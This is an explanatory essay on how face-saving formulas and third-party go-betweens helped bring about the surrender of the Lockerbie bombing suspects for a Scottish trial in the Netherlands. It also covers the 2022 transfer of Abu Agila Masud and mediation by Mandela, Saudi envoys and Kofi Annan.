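# Face-saving formulas and third-party mediators in negotiated surrenders of fugitives

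## Why a state that could give up a fugitive may still refuse

A state where a wanted person is living (the host state) may refuse for years to hand that person to the state demanding the surrender (the requesting state), and then agree once someone changes the place of trial, the messenger or the name of the handover. Such a change is a face-saving formula. One of the best-documented examples followed the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie on 21 December 1988, which killed 270 people.

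In November 1991 prosecutors in Scotland and the United States charged two Libyans, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi and Al Amin Khalifa Fhimah, whom they described as agents of Libyan intelligence. The British and American governments demanded both men, but Libya would not send its citizens to Scotland. Robert Black, a professor of Scots law at Edinburgh, drew up a plan to try them under Scottish law in another country. Libya's deputy foreign minister approved it in January 1994, as Black recounts in *From Lockerbie to Zeist* (2000), but the suspects did not land in the Netherlands for trial until 5 April 1999. Britain and the United States were responsible for most of that delay. They rejected the plan for more than four years, and what they finally offered in August 1998 differed little from it, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Scots law under the microscope*. That does not explain why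 Libya would accept a trial under Scottish law but refuse to send the men to Scotland.

Cases like this one raise a question about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. If a state hosts agents that other states want shut down, what could the others offer that would let the host agree?

### Extradition and the nationality bar

Extradition is the formal legal handover of a suspect or convict from one state to another, with or without the person's consent. International law requires it only where a treaty creates the duty, as Arzt explains in *The Lockerbie "Extradition by Analogy" Agreement* (2002). At that time the United States had extradition treaties with about 110 countries but lacked them with more than eighty others, including Libya. The Congressional Research Service compares these treaties to contracts, and most disputes concern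 the exceptions. Typically the act must be a crime in both states, and the requesting state may try the person only for the offence named in its request. Many treaties also exclude political offences or cases that carry the death penalty.

Even without a treaty, international law lets a state surrender anyone it likes, subject to human rights, whether as a courtesy or in the hope of similar treatment later. The obstacle for Libya was Article 493 of its own code of criminal procedure, which bars the extradition of Libyan citizens.

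Many states bar the extradition of their own nationals. The bar is typical of civil law countries, whose legal systems rest on codes. Julié and Fauvarque's *The rule against the extradition of nationals* lists Germany, Greece and Poland among the states that put it in their constitutions. France and Lebanon have it in ordinary legislation. Britain, the United States and Australia, which are common law countries, do extradite their citizens. In 1878 a British royal commission set out the traditional reasons for the bar: a citizen ought not to be taken from his natural judges, the state owes him the protection of its laws, foreign courts may not treat a foreigner fairly, and he would have to defend himself in a strange language, far from friends and character witnesses. A change of venue can partly address the worries about hostile courts and isolation, but not the belief that only a man's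 own judges may try him.

The bar on extraditing nationals is more recent and less absolute than its defenders tend to suggest. Julié and Fauvarque point to French conventions with Spain in 1765 and Switzerland in 1777 that allowed the extradition of nationals, although *The Decline of the Nationality Exception in European Extradition* (Deen-Racsmány and Blekxtoon, 2005) describes refusal as a right that states have accepted for centuries. The bar spread across continental Europe only in the nineteenth century. Since 2004 the European Arrest Warrant has largely removed it between members of the European Union when the purpose is prosecution, and Germany, Poland and Cyprus amended their constitutions to comply. Under an older European convention, the Netherlands will send a Dutch citizen abroad for trial if the requesting state guarantees that he may serve any prison sentence at home.

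Libyan officials found another way around their own rule. Article 493 restrained the government but did not stop the suspects from leaving voluntarily. According to Black, the government expected them to agree in October 1993 to a trial in Scotland and was surprised and embarrassed when they refused. Their lawyer told Black that years of publicity had made an impartial Scottish jury impossible, and that they feared American special forces might seize them in Scotland. Black had advised the Libyan government on Scottish procedure without pay, at the suggestion of British businessmen who wanted contracts in Libya. Two men under house arrest, whom prosecutors called agents of the Libyan state, probably did not make the final decision. Arzt treats the consent of Libya's leader, Muammar Qadhafi, as an absolute condition of the trial. But the legal fiction that the suspects decided for themselves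 was useful because it let Libya allow the men to go to trial without extraditing them.

### Extradite or prosecute

A bar on extraditing nationals would make every home country a refuge for its own citizens if there were no other way to bring them to justice. Suriname comes close to this today. Fudoli (2025), in *Prohibition on Extradition of Nationals Limits Extradition by Suriname*, finds no practical alternative there for trying citizens over crimes committed abroad. The usual remedy is a treaty rule called *aut dedere aut judicare*, "extradite or prosecute". The International Law Commission, in *The obligation to extradite or prosecute (aut dedere aut judicare)* (2014), traces the idea to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who held that a state should either punish the guilty person or hand him over. Modern treaties refer to prosecution instead of punishment because the accused may be innocent.

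Libya relied on the version in the Montreal Convention of 1971, a treaty on attacks against civil aircraft which Britain and the United States had also joined. The *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (1971), as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, requires a state that finds a suspect on its territory to take him into custody where the circumstances warrant it, make a preliminary enquiry and report the findings to the other states concerned. The state must also give its courts jurisdiction over the offence, even if the crime took place elsewhere. If it does not extradite him, it must "without exception whatsoever" submit the case to its prosecuting authorities, who decide as they would in any ordinary serious case. Extradition remains subject to the host state's own law, so a state whose law bars the extradition of its nationals can still refuse to hand them over.

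A host state can satisfy a treaty duty to extradite or prosecute a suspect without ever holding a trial. In a 2012 case between Belgium and Senegal, the International Court of Justice interpreted this duty in the Convention against Torture. It held that the state is obliged to prosecute, even if nobody has asked for the suspect, and may choose to extradite instead. But it left national authorities to judge whether the evidence justifies proceedings.

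Libya arrested the two men and appointed a supreme court judge to examine the case. The British and American governments refused to give the judge their evidence, although the convention requires its members to afford one another "the greatest measure of assistance". On the text alone, Libya had a respectable argument. But prosecutors accused the men of acting for Libyan intelligence, so a Libyan prosecution would have meant a government investigating itself, and the convention has no exception for that. The United Nations Security Council avoided the problem by ordering Libya to comply and imposing sanctions from April 1992. That month the International Court of Justice declined to restrain Britain and the United States. In 1998 it decided that it could hear Libya's complaint, but it had not ruled on the substance by the time the criminal trial ended. During those years Libya could say publicly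 that it was obeying a treaty and its accusers were not. Simply handing the men over would have meant dropping a claim that no court had rejected.

### Four things a host may fear

Legal objections are often only part of the reason for a refusal. The host state may also want to keep using the fugitive. Klaus Barbie had headed the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, in Lyon. The US Army's Counter Intelligence Corps recruited him in occupied Germany in 1947. When France asked for him, American officers protected him, and in 1951 they arranged his escape to Bolivia. *Klaus Barbie and the United States Government* (Ryan, 1983), a report for the US Justice Department, found that the officers sought no personal gain and acted in what they believed were the interests of the Army and the government. Changing the venue or wording of a surrender does little to overcome this motive, since any real surrender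 ends the fugitive's service.

Barbie's escape also ended his work for the Army in Germany, so by 1951 the wish to keep his services cannot explain much, and concern about what he might tell a French court explains more. *Analysis of the Investigative Records Repository (IRR) File of Klaus Barbie* reports the Corps' reasoning that he knew too much about the German spies it had placed in European Communist organisations, and suggests that the embarrassment of having recruited him mattered as much. *The Barbie Case*, an editorial on Ryan's findings, gives the same two motives. Ryan was more careful, and wrote that the documents settle what happened but may always leave questions about why. Libya had a similar worry about its two agents. Before the handover it obtained a written United Nations assurance that they would "not be used to undermine the Libyan regime". Some of the victims' relatives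 took this for a secret grant of immunity, but Arzt reads it more narrowly, as a promise that nobody would exploit the two men for propaganda.

A host government that has no use for the fugitive and nothing to hide may still refuse because it fears looking weak at home. Libya first answered in 1991 that the demand interfered in its internal affairs. A leader who has said so in public and then complies may lose support, which political scientists call an audience cost, and will want a reason to give supporters. This fear is the hardest motive to document because leaders rarely admit it. Libya put its losses from the sanctions at $25 billion, but that figure shows little about how much Qadhafi would have given up to avoid humiliation, because for most of the period Libya's opponents were rejecting the terms it had accepted.

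Finally, a host may believe that surrender would break a legal or religious duty. The Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan from 1996, invoked Islam when the United States demanded Osama bin Laden. Hosts hold firmly to some of these duties but set others aside when they want to. Lebanon's bar on extraditing nationals protected Carlos Ghosn, the car executive who fled there from Japan. Yet in 2019, according to press reports that Julié and Fauvarque cite, Lebanon had sent one of its citizens, Ali Salameh, to the United States. The justice minister explained that Salameh was also an American, whereas Ghosn was not Japanese. Libya was also inconsistent in its religious objection. According to a chronology in The Independent, on 17 February 1994 Britain turned down a Libyan offer of trial before a Muslim court, five weeks after Libya had approved a trial under Scottish law. A requesting state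 would therefore do well to check whether the host has set aside such a duty before.

### What a formula changes, and who carries it

A face-saving formula is a change in the form, venue, route or name of a surrender that lets the host yield without appearing to obey. The requesting state still gets what it wanted, which in a criminal case is the suspect before a court that can convict. A bribe instead offers the host something unconnected to the handover, such as aid or a trade deal, and it can succeed even if everyone sees the host give in. A threat, such as the sanctions on Libya, makes refusal more damaging to the host. If Britain had agreed to a trial in Tripoli before a Libyan judge, it would have changed the substance of its demand.

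Real settlements often combine face-saving with material concessions. Libya got both a new venue and relief from sanctions, and either could have persuaded it to surrender the suspects. The Lockerbie plan also replaced the jury with judges, after the suspects had objected that a Scottish jury would be biased. That change may have affected their chances at trial as well as Libya's dignity. Whether an arrangement counts as a face-saving formula is therefore partly a question of degree, and depends on how much of the original demand survives.

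Someone also has to carry the proposal between the governments, particularly when they will not speak to each other. The United Nations' *Handbook on the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes between States* (1992) treats good offices, mediation and arbitration as separate methods. A third party that lends its good offices helps the sides talk but proposes no terms. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 12 Audio podcast* gives the example of Kuwait, which has offered to facilitate the settlement of disputes in the Middle East. A mediator also proposes terms, as President Jimmy Carter did in 1978 when he and his staff drafted them for Egypt and Israel at Camp David. The parties can refuse a settlement under either method.

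Parties to an arbitration agree beforehand to accept the ruling, so they give up the freedom to reject it. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which began work in The Hague in 1981, arbitrates financial claims between the two countries. The Montreal Convention also provides for arbitration, and lets a party go to the International Court of Justice if the parties cannot agree within six months on how to organise it. Libya went to the court in March 1992, but Britain and the United States disputed its right to hear the case. When they eventually needed a go-between, they let Kofi Annan, the United Nations secretary-general, explain their terms to Libya but gave him no authority to negotiate them.

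## The Scottish court in the Netherlands

Ibrahim Legwell, the Libyan lawyer who led the suspects' international defence team, told Black in October 1993 that their main reason for refusing a trial in Scotland was the risk of a prejudiced jury, followed by their fear of seizure by American forces. They did not object to Scots law or Scottish judges, and the Libyan government had already indicated to Black that it thought a Scottish trial would be fair.

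In a letter he gave Legwell on 10 January 1994, Black proposed a trial outside Scotland, ideally in the Netherlands, under the procedure that Scottish courts use for serious crimes. A panel of judges would replace the usual jury of fifteen and decide both guilt and points of law. The plan fully met the objection about the jury but only partly addressed the fear of seizure, since American forces could also reach the Netherlands.

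Legwell replied on 12 January that his clients found the scheme wholly acceptable and would surrender voluntarily if Britain set up such a court. In a letter of approval dated the same day, the deputy foreign minister promised only that Libya would not obstruct the men, so its ban on extraditing Libyans remained in place.

### The British refusal

Black took the letters to the Foreign Office and to the Crown Office, which runs Scottish prosecutions. They replied, in his words, that the scheme was "impossible, impracticable and inherently undesirable". The British government held that the Security Council had already ordered Libya to deliver the men to a British or American court, and that Libya should change any law that prevented this, including its constitution if necessary. Over the years British sources also raised six specific objections. Black replied to them in the *Scots Law Times*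 in November 1997 and believes he showed that none had merit. Early in 1998 Lord Hardie, who as Lord Advocate was Scotland's chief prosecutor, attacked the scheme in the same journal.

The claim that the plan was impracticable looks weak in hindsight, because Britain had its legislation and its treaty with the Netherlands within twenty-five days of the two governments' offer in August 1998. The argument from the Council's orders was better, because those orders bound Libya and a state cannot normally use its own law to excuse breaking an international duty. But the Council could change its orders, and Britain and the United States, as permanent members, could ask it to.

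The remaining objection, that the plan was undesirable in itself, is harder to dismiss. A state that defied the Council for years would get better terms than one that obeyed at once, and other states might learn from that. Britain and the United States evidently still worried about this when they gave way, since they called their offer "an exceptional measure".

### What changed by August 1998

On 27 February 1998 the International Court of Justice ruled that it could hear Libya's complaint, but this was only a partial victory. The judges left it to a full hearing to decide whether the Security Council's resolutions had overridden Libya's rights under the Montreal Convention. As the United Kingdom (1999) pointed out in its next written pleading, the court also did not accept jurisdiction over Libya's wider claims about sovereignty and the use of force. Still, Britain now faced years of argument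 over whether it had broken the Convention.

It is doubtful that this affected British policy much. Anthony Aust, a Foreign Office lawyer who advised on the affair throughout, calls the proceedings at the court a "sideshow" in *Lockerbie* (2000). As Britain's deputy agent in the case, he had some reason to play them down, but the dates support his view. Britain's ambassador to the United Nations was still opposing a trial in a third country on 20 March, and a Foreign Office minister opposed it in the House of Commons on 29 April.

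The change of policy more closely followed a threat to the sanctions. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity, which represented nearly every African state, resolved that its members would stop applying them from September unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a neutral country. An air embargo achieves little if the target's neighbours ignore it. The two governments made their offer on 24 August, a week before the deadline. In their letter, they did not mention the threat but noted that the African organisation, the Arab League and two other groupings had "recently" endorsed such a trial, citing endorsements that dated back to 1994.

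Libya was losing patience as well. In April 1998 the secretary-general of the Arab League warned Black and Jim Swire, the spokesman for the British victims' families, that Libya was thinking of withdrawing its consent. The two men met Qadhafi in Tripoli on 20 April, and he complained at length about British inflexibility. They suggested that the new Labour government might be more flexible than the Conservatives had been, and left with an assurance that Libya's policy would stand for at least another six months. Libya might have withdrawn its offer if London and Washington had waited until the end of the year.

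### From the letter to the courtroom

The two governments sent the letter of 24 August to Kofi Annan, with drafts of the British legislation and the Dutch treaty attached. They offered a trial before a Scottish court in the Netherlands, with three Scottish High Court judges and no jury. The two men would have safe passage from Libya, and neither government would seek to move them to any other jurisdiction during the trial. The men would go home if acquitted and serve their sentences in the United Kingdom if convicted. Libya had to deliver the men, the evidence and the witnesses. The two governments reserved the right to propose further sanctions and withdraw the offer if Libya did not respond promptly.

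Three days later the UN Security Council (1998), in *Security Council resolution 1192 (1998) on Lockerbie case*, turned the offer into binding orders. It ordered Libya to ensure that the men appeared and to make witnesses available at the court's request, and it ordered the Netherlands to detain the men when they landed. The Council would suspend the sanctions as soon as Annan reported that the men had arrived and that Libya had satisfied French judges about the 1989 bombing of UTA 772, a French airliner. Suspension did not depend on a conviction, so the requesting states bore the risk of an acquittal.

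Both sides could present this vote as a success. The resolution first demands "once again" that Libya comply, and Britain later cited it as proof that Libya had been in breach all along. Libya's representative told the Council that he welcomed the American and British "acceptance" of a proposal that the Arab League and the Organisation of African Unity had made more than four years earlier. He called Libya's agreement to a Scottish court in the Netherlands "a serious, irreversible position".

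On 16 September, Britain then gave a Scottish court the necessary power to sit abroad through an Order in Council, a form of legislation that ministers can make without taking a bill through Parliament. A 1946 statute lets them use such orders to carry out Security Council decisions, so the resolution had to come first. A bill would have been slower and might have been riskier. As Aust notes, a bill that singles out particular private interests can trigger a procedure in which the people affected may object and bring evidence.

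Two days later, the governments of the Netherlands and the United Kingdom (1998) signed their *Agreement … concerning a Scottish trial in the Netherlands*. They limited it to one year because the Dutch government could conclude a treaty of that length without parliamentary approval. The agreement included an option to extend it, which they later used.

The men reached the court through two transfers. The first, from Libya to the Netherlands, was not an extradition, because Libya described the men as volunteers and the United Nations flew them out on an Italian aircraft. Once they landed, Britain would ask the Netherlands to hand them to the Scottish court "in accordance with the relevant treaties". The treaties Aust cites include the European Convention on Extradition, which both countries had joined. Libya therefore had no part in the formal legal request. Arzt calls the whole arrangement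 "extradition by analogy", because negotiated terms took the place of the extradition treaty that Libya lacked with Britain and the United States.

The court sat at Kamp van Zeist, a former NATO base near Utrecht. Dutch law applied there except where it conflicted with regulations the court made. A regulation the Dutch government objected to stayed in force until the British and Dutch governments settled the dispute. Dutch officials needed the registrar's consent to enter on duty, except in a fire or similar emergency. The court could try only the two Libyans, though it could also detain witnesses while they gave evidence and imprison people for contempt. The agreement between the two governments would lapse the day after the case ended. The court's judges and prosecutors had diplomatic immunity, which the British ambassador in The Hague could waive.

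The choice of site nearly revived the fear of seizure, because the US Air Force still had treaty rights of access to the base. Black and Swire learned of the choice from a journalist while in Tripoli in September and had to tell the Libyan government themselves. Black expected the Libyans to accuse Britain of bad faith and abandon the plan. When they did not, he was convinced that they wanted a trial. The written terms may have reassured the Libyans. The Dutch authorities were responsible for security outside the premises, and Britain could move the men only to its own territory, either to serve a sentence or for a jury trial in Scotland that the men had requested in writing and confirmed in person before the court.

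The United Nations had arranged the flight by mid-November 1998, but the men did not board for almost five months. Libya wanted more information, including where and how they would serve any sentence. Because Britain and the United States refused to deal with Libya directly, go-betweens carried the answers, including a letter from Annan dated 17 February 1999. The men landed on 5 April, and the Council suspended the sanctions that day.

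### What each side gave up

The final terms divided the main points in dispute as follows.

| | Britain and the United States | Libya and the suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Gave up a trial on their own soil | Gave up a trial in Libya, but kept the men off their accusers' territory unless convicted |
| Law | Kept Scots law and rules of evidence; the United States gave up a trial under its own law | Gave up Libyan law |
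| Judges | Kept Scottish judges | Gave up a Libyan judge |
| Jury | Gave up the jury of fifteen | Avoided a jury, with the option of asking for one in Scotland |
| Prison | Kept imprisonment in the United Kingdom | Gave up imprisonment in Libya, but gained safe passage home after an acquittal |

Apart from giving up the jury, Britain conceded little that was likely to change the verdict. The United States conceded more. Although 190 of the 270 dead were American, no American judge, jury or prison had any part in the case, and the US government agreed to pay a substantial share of the cost. Libya gave up control over almost everything that happened after the suspects flew to the Netherlands, in exchange for a courtroom outside its accusers' territory and relief from costly sanctions.

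### The verdicts and the critics

The trial opened on 3 May 2000, after the defence had asked for time to prepare. On 31 January 2001 the judges convicted Megrahi of murder and acquitted Fhimah. Megrahi received a life sentence, and an appeal court upheld his conviction on 14 March 2002. According to Arzt, no national civilian court had previously held an entire criminal trial in another sovereign country. The trial and appeal cost about £74.5 million. Britain had to pay all the costs under the agreement, and it had its own arrangement with the United States.

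When the trial began, Qadhafi said he would accept the outcome. After the verdict, he announced that he had proof of Megrahi's innocence and that the judges could commit suicide, resign or admit the truth. He never produced the proof. Because the trial was held abroad, no Libyan court or official had reached the verdict, so Qadhafi was free to condemn it in 2001 even though he had handed over the men in 1999.

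The court had little power over witnesses in other countries. The Security Council had ordered Libya to produce anyone the court asked for, but other states had only a general duty to cooperate, and a treaty between Britain and the Netherlands could not bind them. So Scottish prosecutors and police had to make arrangements with Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Jordan, Japan, Senegal and Malta. Under a 1959 European convention on legal assistance, a witness who ignores a summons from another country normally faces no penalty. To remove one reason for staying away, the Netherlands promised not to arrest witnesses for anything they had done before they arrived, and gave them fifteen days to leave once the court had finished with them. A court in Edinburgh would have had the same trouble with foreign witnesses.

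The harshest criticism came from Hans Köchler, an Austrian philosopher and one of the international observers Annan had nominated at the Council's invitation. Köchler's report of February 2001 objected that lawyers from the US Justice Department had sat with the prosecution throughout, although they had no official role. He also found it incomprehensible that the judges had convicted one man and acquitted the other when the charges rested on the two acting together, and he suspected that politics had influenced the result. The International Progress Organization, which Köchler heads, lists years of later statements about the case, including one on the British government's withholding of evidence and another answering "misunderstandings" of the original report.

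Arzt, who ran a US-funded information service for the victims' families, rejects the idea that this was a show trial. She points out that Scottish rules favour the accused in several ways. A conviction requires evidence from more than one source on each essential element of the crime, and a court may return a verdict of "not proven", which has the same effect as an acquittal. Two independent experts had told Annan in 1997 that the Scottish system was fair. In March 2001 the Lord Advocate, Colin Boyd, wrote that his office had handled the case like any other Scottish prosecution.

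These replies are more convincing about the rules than about the verdict. The split result is weak evidence of political interference, since judges have to weigh the case against each defendant separately. But judges can follow fair rules and still draw the wrong conclusions from the evidence, and Köchler is not the only critic of the verdict. Black, who designed the court, calls Megrahi's conviction "a flagrant miscarriage of justice". Holding the trial without a jury may have sharpened the dispute, because a Scottish jury gives no reasons, whereas the judges published theirs and critics could examine them in detail. Scotland released Megrahi in 2009 because he had cancer, and he died in Libya in 2012. In 2021 judges rejected a posthumous appeal, as Dolley recounts in *Upcoming Lockerbie bombing terror trial in US dredges up Gaddafi*.

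The court was free to acquit, and it acquitted one of the two men Libya had handed over, who then went home. For a requesting state weighing a similar offer, this matters more than the dispute over the evidence.

### The Masud transfer of 2022

Libya handed over a third suspect in December 2022, without a neutral venue or published terms. American prosecutors accuse Abu Agila Masud, a former explosives expert in Libyan intelligence, of building the bomb. The Associated Press' *Libya militia held Lockerbie suspect before handover to US* reconstructs the operation from the accounts of four Libyan officials who spoke anonymously. US officials had raised Masud's name at every meeting for months. The Tripoli government of Abdul Hamid Dbeibah, one of two rival administrations, was at first reluctant and cited the political and legal repercussions, but it gave in that October.

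Armed men took Masud from his home at about 1:30 a.m. on 17 November. A relative told Human Rights Watch that they refused to identify themselves, beat his daughter and one of his sons, and dragged him across the floor. Human Rights Watch's *Libya/US* (2023) traces his detention to Misrata, where a militia allied with Dbeibah held him until the Americans collected him. Apparently no Libyan court ordered or reviewed the transfer. The two suspects of 1991 had feared being seized and tried in America, which is what happened to Masud, although the men who seized him were Libyans.

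The American government maintained that the transfer was legal. Sherwood-Randall (2022) wrote in *Statement from Homeland Security Advisor Dr. Liz Sherwood-Randall* that the United States had "lawfully" taken custody of him. The US embassy added that Interpol had issued a notice asking its members to arrest him.

The Libyan government said nothing for several days. The general prosecutor opened an investigation and said his office had played no part in the transfer. On 15 December, after a public outcry, Dbeibah admitted in a televised speech that his government had played a role. He called the transfer lawful cooperation with an international framework and said Libya had to "wipe the mark of terrorism" from its people's forehead, as the Associated Press reported in *Libya PM admits role in extraditing Lockerbie suspect to U.S* (2022). He too relied on the Interpol notice, but it did little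 to protect him politically because the United States had requested it.

The speech did not settle the dispute. The rival prime minister, Fathi Bashagha, had already called the transfer illegal and demanded Masud's release. Two influential tribal groups condemned it, and protesters in Tripoli carried posters blaming Dbeibah. Libya Update's *MP if Mariami extradition passes without decisive stand it will open door* reports that Jaballa al-Shaibani, a member of parliament, warned that the transfer could lead to other Libyans being handed over. Many Libyans had thought the affair was over. Raseef22's *Abu Agila the Libyan intelligence officer who fell victim to gossip* notes that Qadhafi had already surrendered two suspects and paid the families $2.7 billion in compensation.

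The Masud case shows that a host may surrender a suspect without a face-saving formula if it needs the requesting state's favour badly enough. Dbeibah's claim to office was in dispute after planned elections did not take place, and Jalel Harchaoui, a Libya analyst, saw the handover as one of several "gifts to influential states". The comparison with 1999 is limited, however, because Masud had served the regime that the 2011 uprising overthrew, and a Tripoli court had later sentenced him to ten years in prison for helping to booby-trap cars during that uprising. Qadhafi had been asked to give up men whom prosecutors described as his own agents, and their trial might have implicated him. Dbeibah faced no such danger and could call Masud a terrorist on television.

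In March 2026, Masud's lawyers filed a motion in his Washington case challenging what they call his illegal rendition, meaning a transfer outside the law. A redacted version became public in October. The US government opposes the motion. Precedent favors the government, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that kidnapping a suspect in Mexico did not by itself prevent his trial in the United States.

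Masud allegedly confessed to a Libyan interrogator in 2012, while in detention. Human Rights Watch documented torture in Libyan facilities during those years and urged US authorities not to use any coerced statement. On 6 August 2026 Judge Dabney Friedrich denied the defence's motion to suppress the confession, according to the Justice Department's *Trial Court Denies Defendant's Motion to Suppress his Statement* (2026). Prosecutors may use parts of it at trial.

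The trial has been postponed repeatedly. Friedrich set jury selection for 20 April 2026, according to The National's *Lockerbie bombing suspect's trial scheduled for 20 April 2026* (2025), and later moved it to 26 August. Two days before that date, she postponed it again because prosecutors had just disclosed new evidence, which her order did not describe (Associated Press, *Judge postpones US trial for Libyan man charged in 1988 bombing*, 2026). In September she was considering 19 January 2027 for jury selection, followed by a trial of roughly two months, according to Kunzelman's *US judge eyes January trial date for Libyan man charged in 1988* (2026). The Justice Department's *PanAm 103 Case Information*, a list of court filings updated on 10 November 2026, includes no ruling on the rendition motion.

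## Mandela, the Saudis and the United Nations as go-betweens with Libya

Arzt records that Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, called the August 1998 offer a "take it or leave it" proposition. Libya told the Security Council within days that it accepted, but did not hand over the two suspects for another seven months. The terms of the trial hardly changed in that time, and much of the delay came from the way the two sides communicated.

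Libya's lawyers suspected that the fine print of the British order and the Dutch treaty contained deliberate traps. Since the British and American governments would not talk to them, Hans Corell, the UN's chief lawyer, passed their questions to the governments concerned and brought back formal answers. Black writes on his blog The Lockerbie Case that a face-to-face meeting could have settled these points in a few hours instead of weeks or months.

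Black also came to think that if anyone wanted a pretext to avoid a trial, it was the British and the Americans. The British Cabinet's conclusions of 23 July 1998, quoted in the blog Intel Today's *Lockerbie — Newly Declassified Doc Reveals True Reason of Trial* (2021), give this some support. Ministers thought Qadhafi "must have something personal to fear", and that the offer would "call any bluff on his part". The blog concludes that Tony Blair, the prime minister, agreed to the trial because he was sure Qadhafi would never deliver the men. The quoted lines show only that the government expected to gain from either answer, since a refusal would have strengthened the case for sanctions.

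Libya itself caused some of the delay. On 21 December 1998, the tenth anniversary of the bombing, Qadhafi told Dutch television that he wanted an international court, according to Rowe's *Ten-year search for truth nears its climax* (1999). In late February Libya said the proper venue was the International Court of Justice, which cannot try individuals.

Annan's report to the Security Council, the United Nations' *Letter Dated 5 April 1999 from the Secretary-General* (1999), divides the seven months into two stages. In October and November 1998, Corell and a Libyan team under Kamel Hassan Maghur settled the legal and practical questions. After that only "sensitive political issues" remained, which Annan did not list. Arzt thinks the main one was where the men would serve any sentence. Libya wanted them imprisoned at home or in a third country, and Britain insisted on Scotland. But during Annan's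 visit in December, one of the Libyan lawyers told the British journalist William Shawcross that Libya was ready to give way on prison and that only the sanctions were still in dispute. Libyan ministers were pressing Annan on the prison question during the same visit, so they may have been holding back a concession they had already decided to make.

### Mandela's standing in Tripoli

Nelson Mandela, the South African president, had been working on the dispute for longer than Annan. According to Rowe, victims' families asked Mandela in about 1996 to act as an honest broker. Qadhafi had supported Mandela's party, the African National Congress, during its struggle against apartheid, and Mandela was openly grateful.

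In October 1997 Mandela visited Libya on his way to a Commonwealth summit in Edinburgh and again on his way home. British officials thought it would be "disastrous" if he raised the Lockerbie case at the summit (Peachey, 2021, *Blair tried to gag Nelson Mandela over Qaddafi relationship*). A week beforehand, Blair wrote to ask him to avoid the subject and offered a private talk instead, but Mandela spoke about it anyway, saying that no country should be "the complainant, the prosecutor and the judge" (STV News, *Blair urged Mandela not to raise 'sensitive subject' of Lockerbie*).

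Albert Hoffmann, the chief legal adviser at South Africa's foreign ministry, told Mandela's office that Britain and the United States were free to demand extradition and Libya was equally free to refuse it. Edmunds (1997), in *US, UK stance on Libya challenged*, reports that Hoffmann suggested a special tribunal whose members the parties would agree on. Mandela's office played down the idea that he was mediating, and he was hardly neutral, since he backed Libya's demand for a trial outside Britain and the United States and questioned the sanctions. Britain kept to its policy for another ten months.

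On 29 October, during the second visit, Mandela gave Qadhafi the Good Hope Medal, South Africa's highest honour. Judson starts from this award in *A Medal of Good Hope*, a case study for students of diplomacy, and asks why Mandela intervened on behalf of a man whom most governments shunned. She examines his "moral capital" and what she calls the "moral diplomacy" of South Africa and other middle powers. In *Strategic Moral Diplomacy*, published under the name Boyd-Judson (2011), she draws on interviews with negotiators in Libya's case and three others, and argues that it can be useful, as well as ethical, to assume that an enemy has moral concerns that are just.

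Mandela's conduct fits that account. He treated Libya's objection to a Scottish trial as a question of justice, while the British Foreign Office treated it as an excuse. The court he later recommended did not meet the objection as he had put it, because Scotland still supplied both the prosecutor and the judges, but Libya accepted it. Perhaps Libya cared more about having a statesman of his rank take its complaint seriously than about having the complaint fully satisfied. But the prospect of relief from sanctions also gave Libya a reason to accept, so we cannot tell from this case how much Mandela's respect mattered by itself.

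### The Saudi route to Washington

Mandela's friendship with Qadhafi counted for little in Washington, where his visits to Libya had caused anger. Saudi Arabia had better access through its ambassador there, Prince Bandar bin Sultan, who knew President Bill Clinton well enough to be his guest for a film at the White House. According to Time, Bandar arrived unannounced at a lunch that Mandela was giving for Clinton in South Africa in March 1998. He began to press Clinton about Libya, and Mandela then joined in. The United States changed its policy that summer, but African states had threatened to abandon the sanctions in the meantime, and that threat is the more likely cause.

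King Fahd and Crown Prince Abdullah gave the Saudi effort its authority, but Abdullah left the travelling to Bandar. Mandela similarly relied on Jakes Gerwel, the director-general of his office. In early February 1999 Gerwel met Robin Cook, the British foreign secretary, in London, and within days he and Bandar met Qadhafi in Tripoli. Corell later said that all the delegations understood that information had to pass through the United Nations. Gerwel's journey suggests that Britain was less strict about this than its public position implied, and that sending an envoy who could talk to both governments in the same week was quicker than exchanging formal questions.

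The mission succeeded. On 13 February 1999, South Africa announced a "common understanding" on every outstanding issue (Office of the President, *Mandela Discussions with Qaddafi on Lockerbie Issue*, 1999). Qadhafi had confirmed it in a letter to Mandela dated 9 February. That May, Mandela gave both envoys awards at a lunch in Cape Town (Mail & Guardian, *Mandela to Honour Lockerbie Aides*, 1999).

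### Annan's mandate

Unlike Mandela and the Saudis, Annan could speak for the Security Council, but only within narrow limits. In Resolution 1192, the Council asked him to help with the physical transfer of the suspects and invited him to nominate observers for the trial. In 1992 it had asked his predecessor, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, to seek Libya's cooperation, but he in effect only delivered messages for three Western governments, and Libya ignored him. Arzt argues that Annan was better placed because six years of sanctions had by then hurt the Libyan economy.

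Shawcross (2000) travelled with Annan on his visit of 5 December 1998 and describes it in *The dictator and the deal in the desert*. Albright warned Annan not to go unless he expected to get something. Cook reminded him that he could not negotiate, but thought that going might sway Qadhafi. Annan waited for a day and was diverted to Tripoli without explanation before Libyan officials drove him into the desert to a tent heated by a bonfire.

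Qadhafi cited clauses of the resolutions and said their wording was so strict that Libya might never be able to prove it had complied. He asked what would stop Britain and the United States from finding new reasons to keep the sanctions. Annan replied that once the Council had suspended them, it would find it almost impossible to reimpose them. He also appealed to Qadhafi's vanity, saying he had made hard decisions for his country before and could make one more. Qadhafi said he would try to work the matter out because Annan was "a brother African from a friendly state", not because of threats.

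Qadhafi also insisted that the decision belonged to the People's Congress, Libya's parliament. Few outsiders believed this, since the Congress generally did what he wanted, but it meant he did not have to announce the surrender as his own order. The Congress duly approved the agreement in principle ten days later. At the airport, Annan said on camera only that he had found the Leader "in good health". He explained to Shawcross that they had agreed on this line so that Qadhafi would not seem unduly influenced by the visit.

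Annan left without the suspects. Two days later he met Mandela and Crown Prince Abdullah in the United Arab Emirates and formally asked them to work with him. When asked in April whether Qadhafi had suggested this, Annan said the idea was his own, according to a United Nations (1999) transcript. Mandela and Abdullah had both been pressing Libya's case since at least the previous spring, so Annan's request mainly gave them official standing. South Africa said in a February statement that Annan had "mandated" their initiative. Annan could also offer something that Libya's friends could not, because the suspension of sanctions depended on his report.

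### The letter of 17 February 1999

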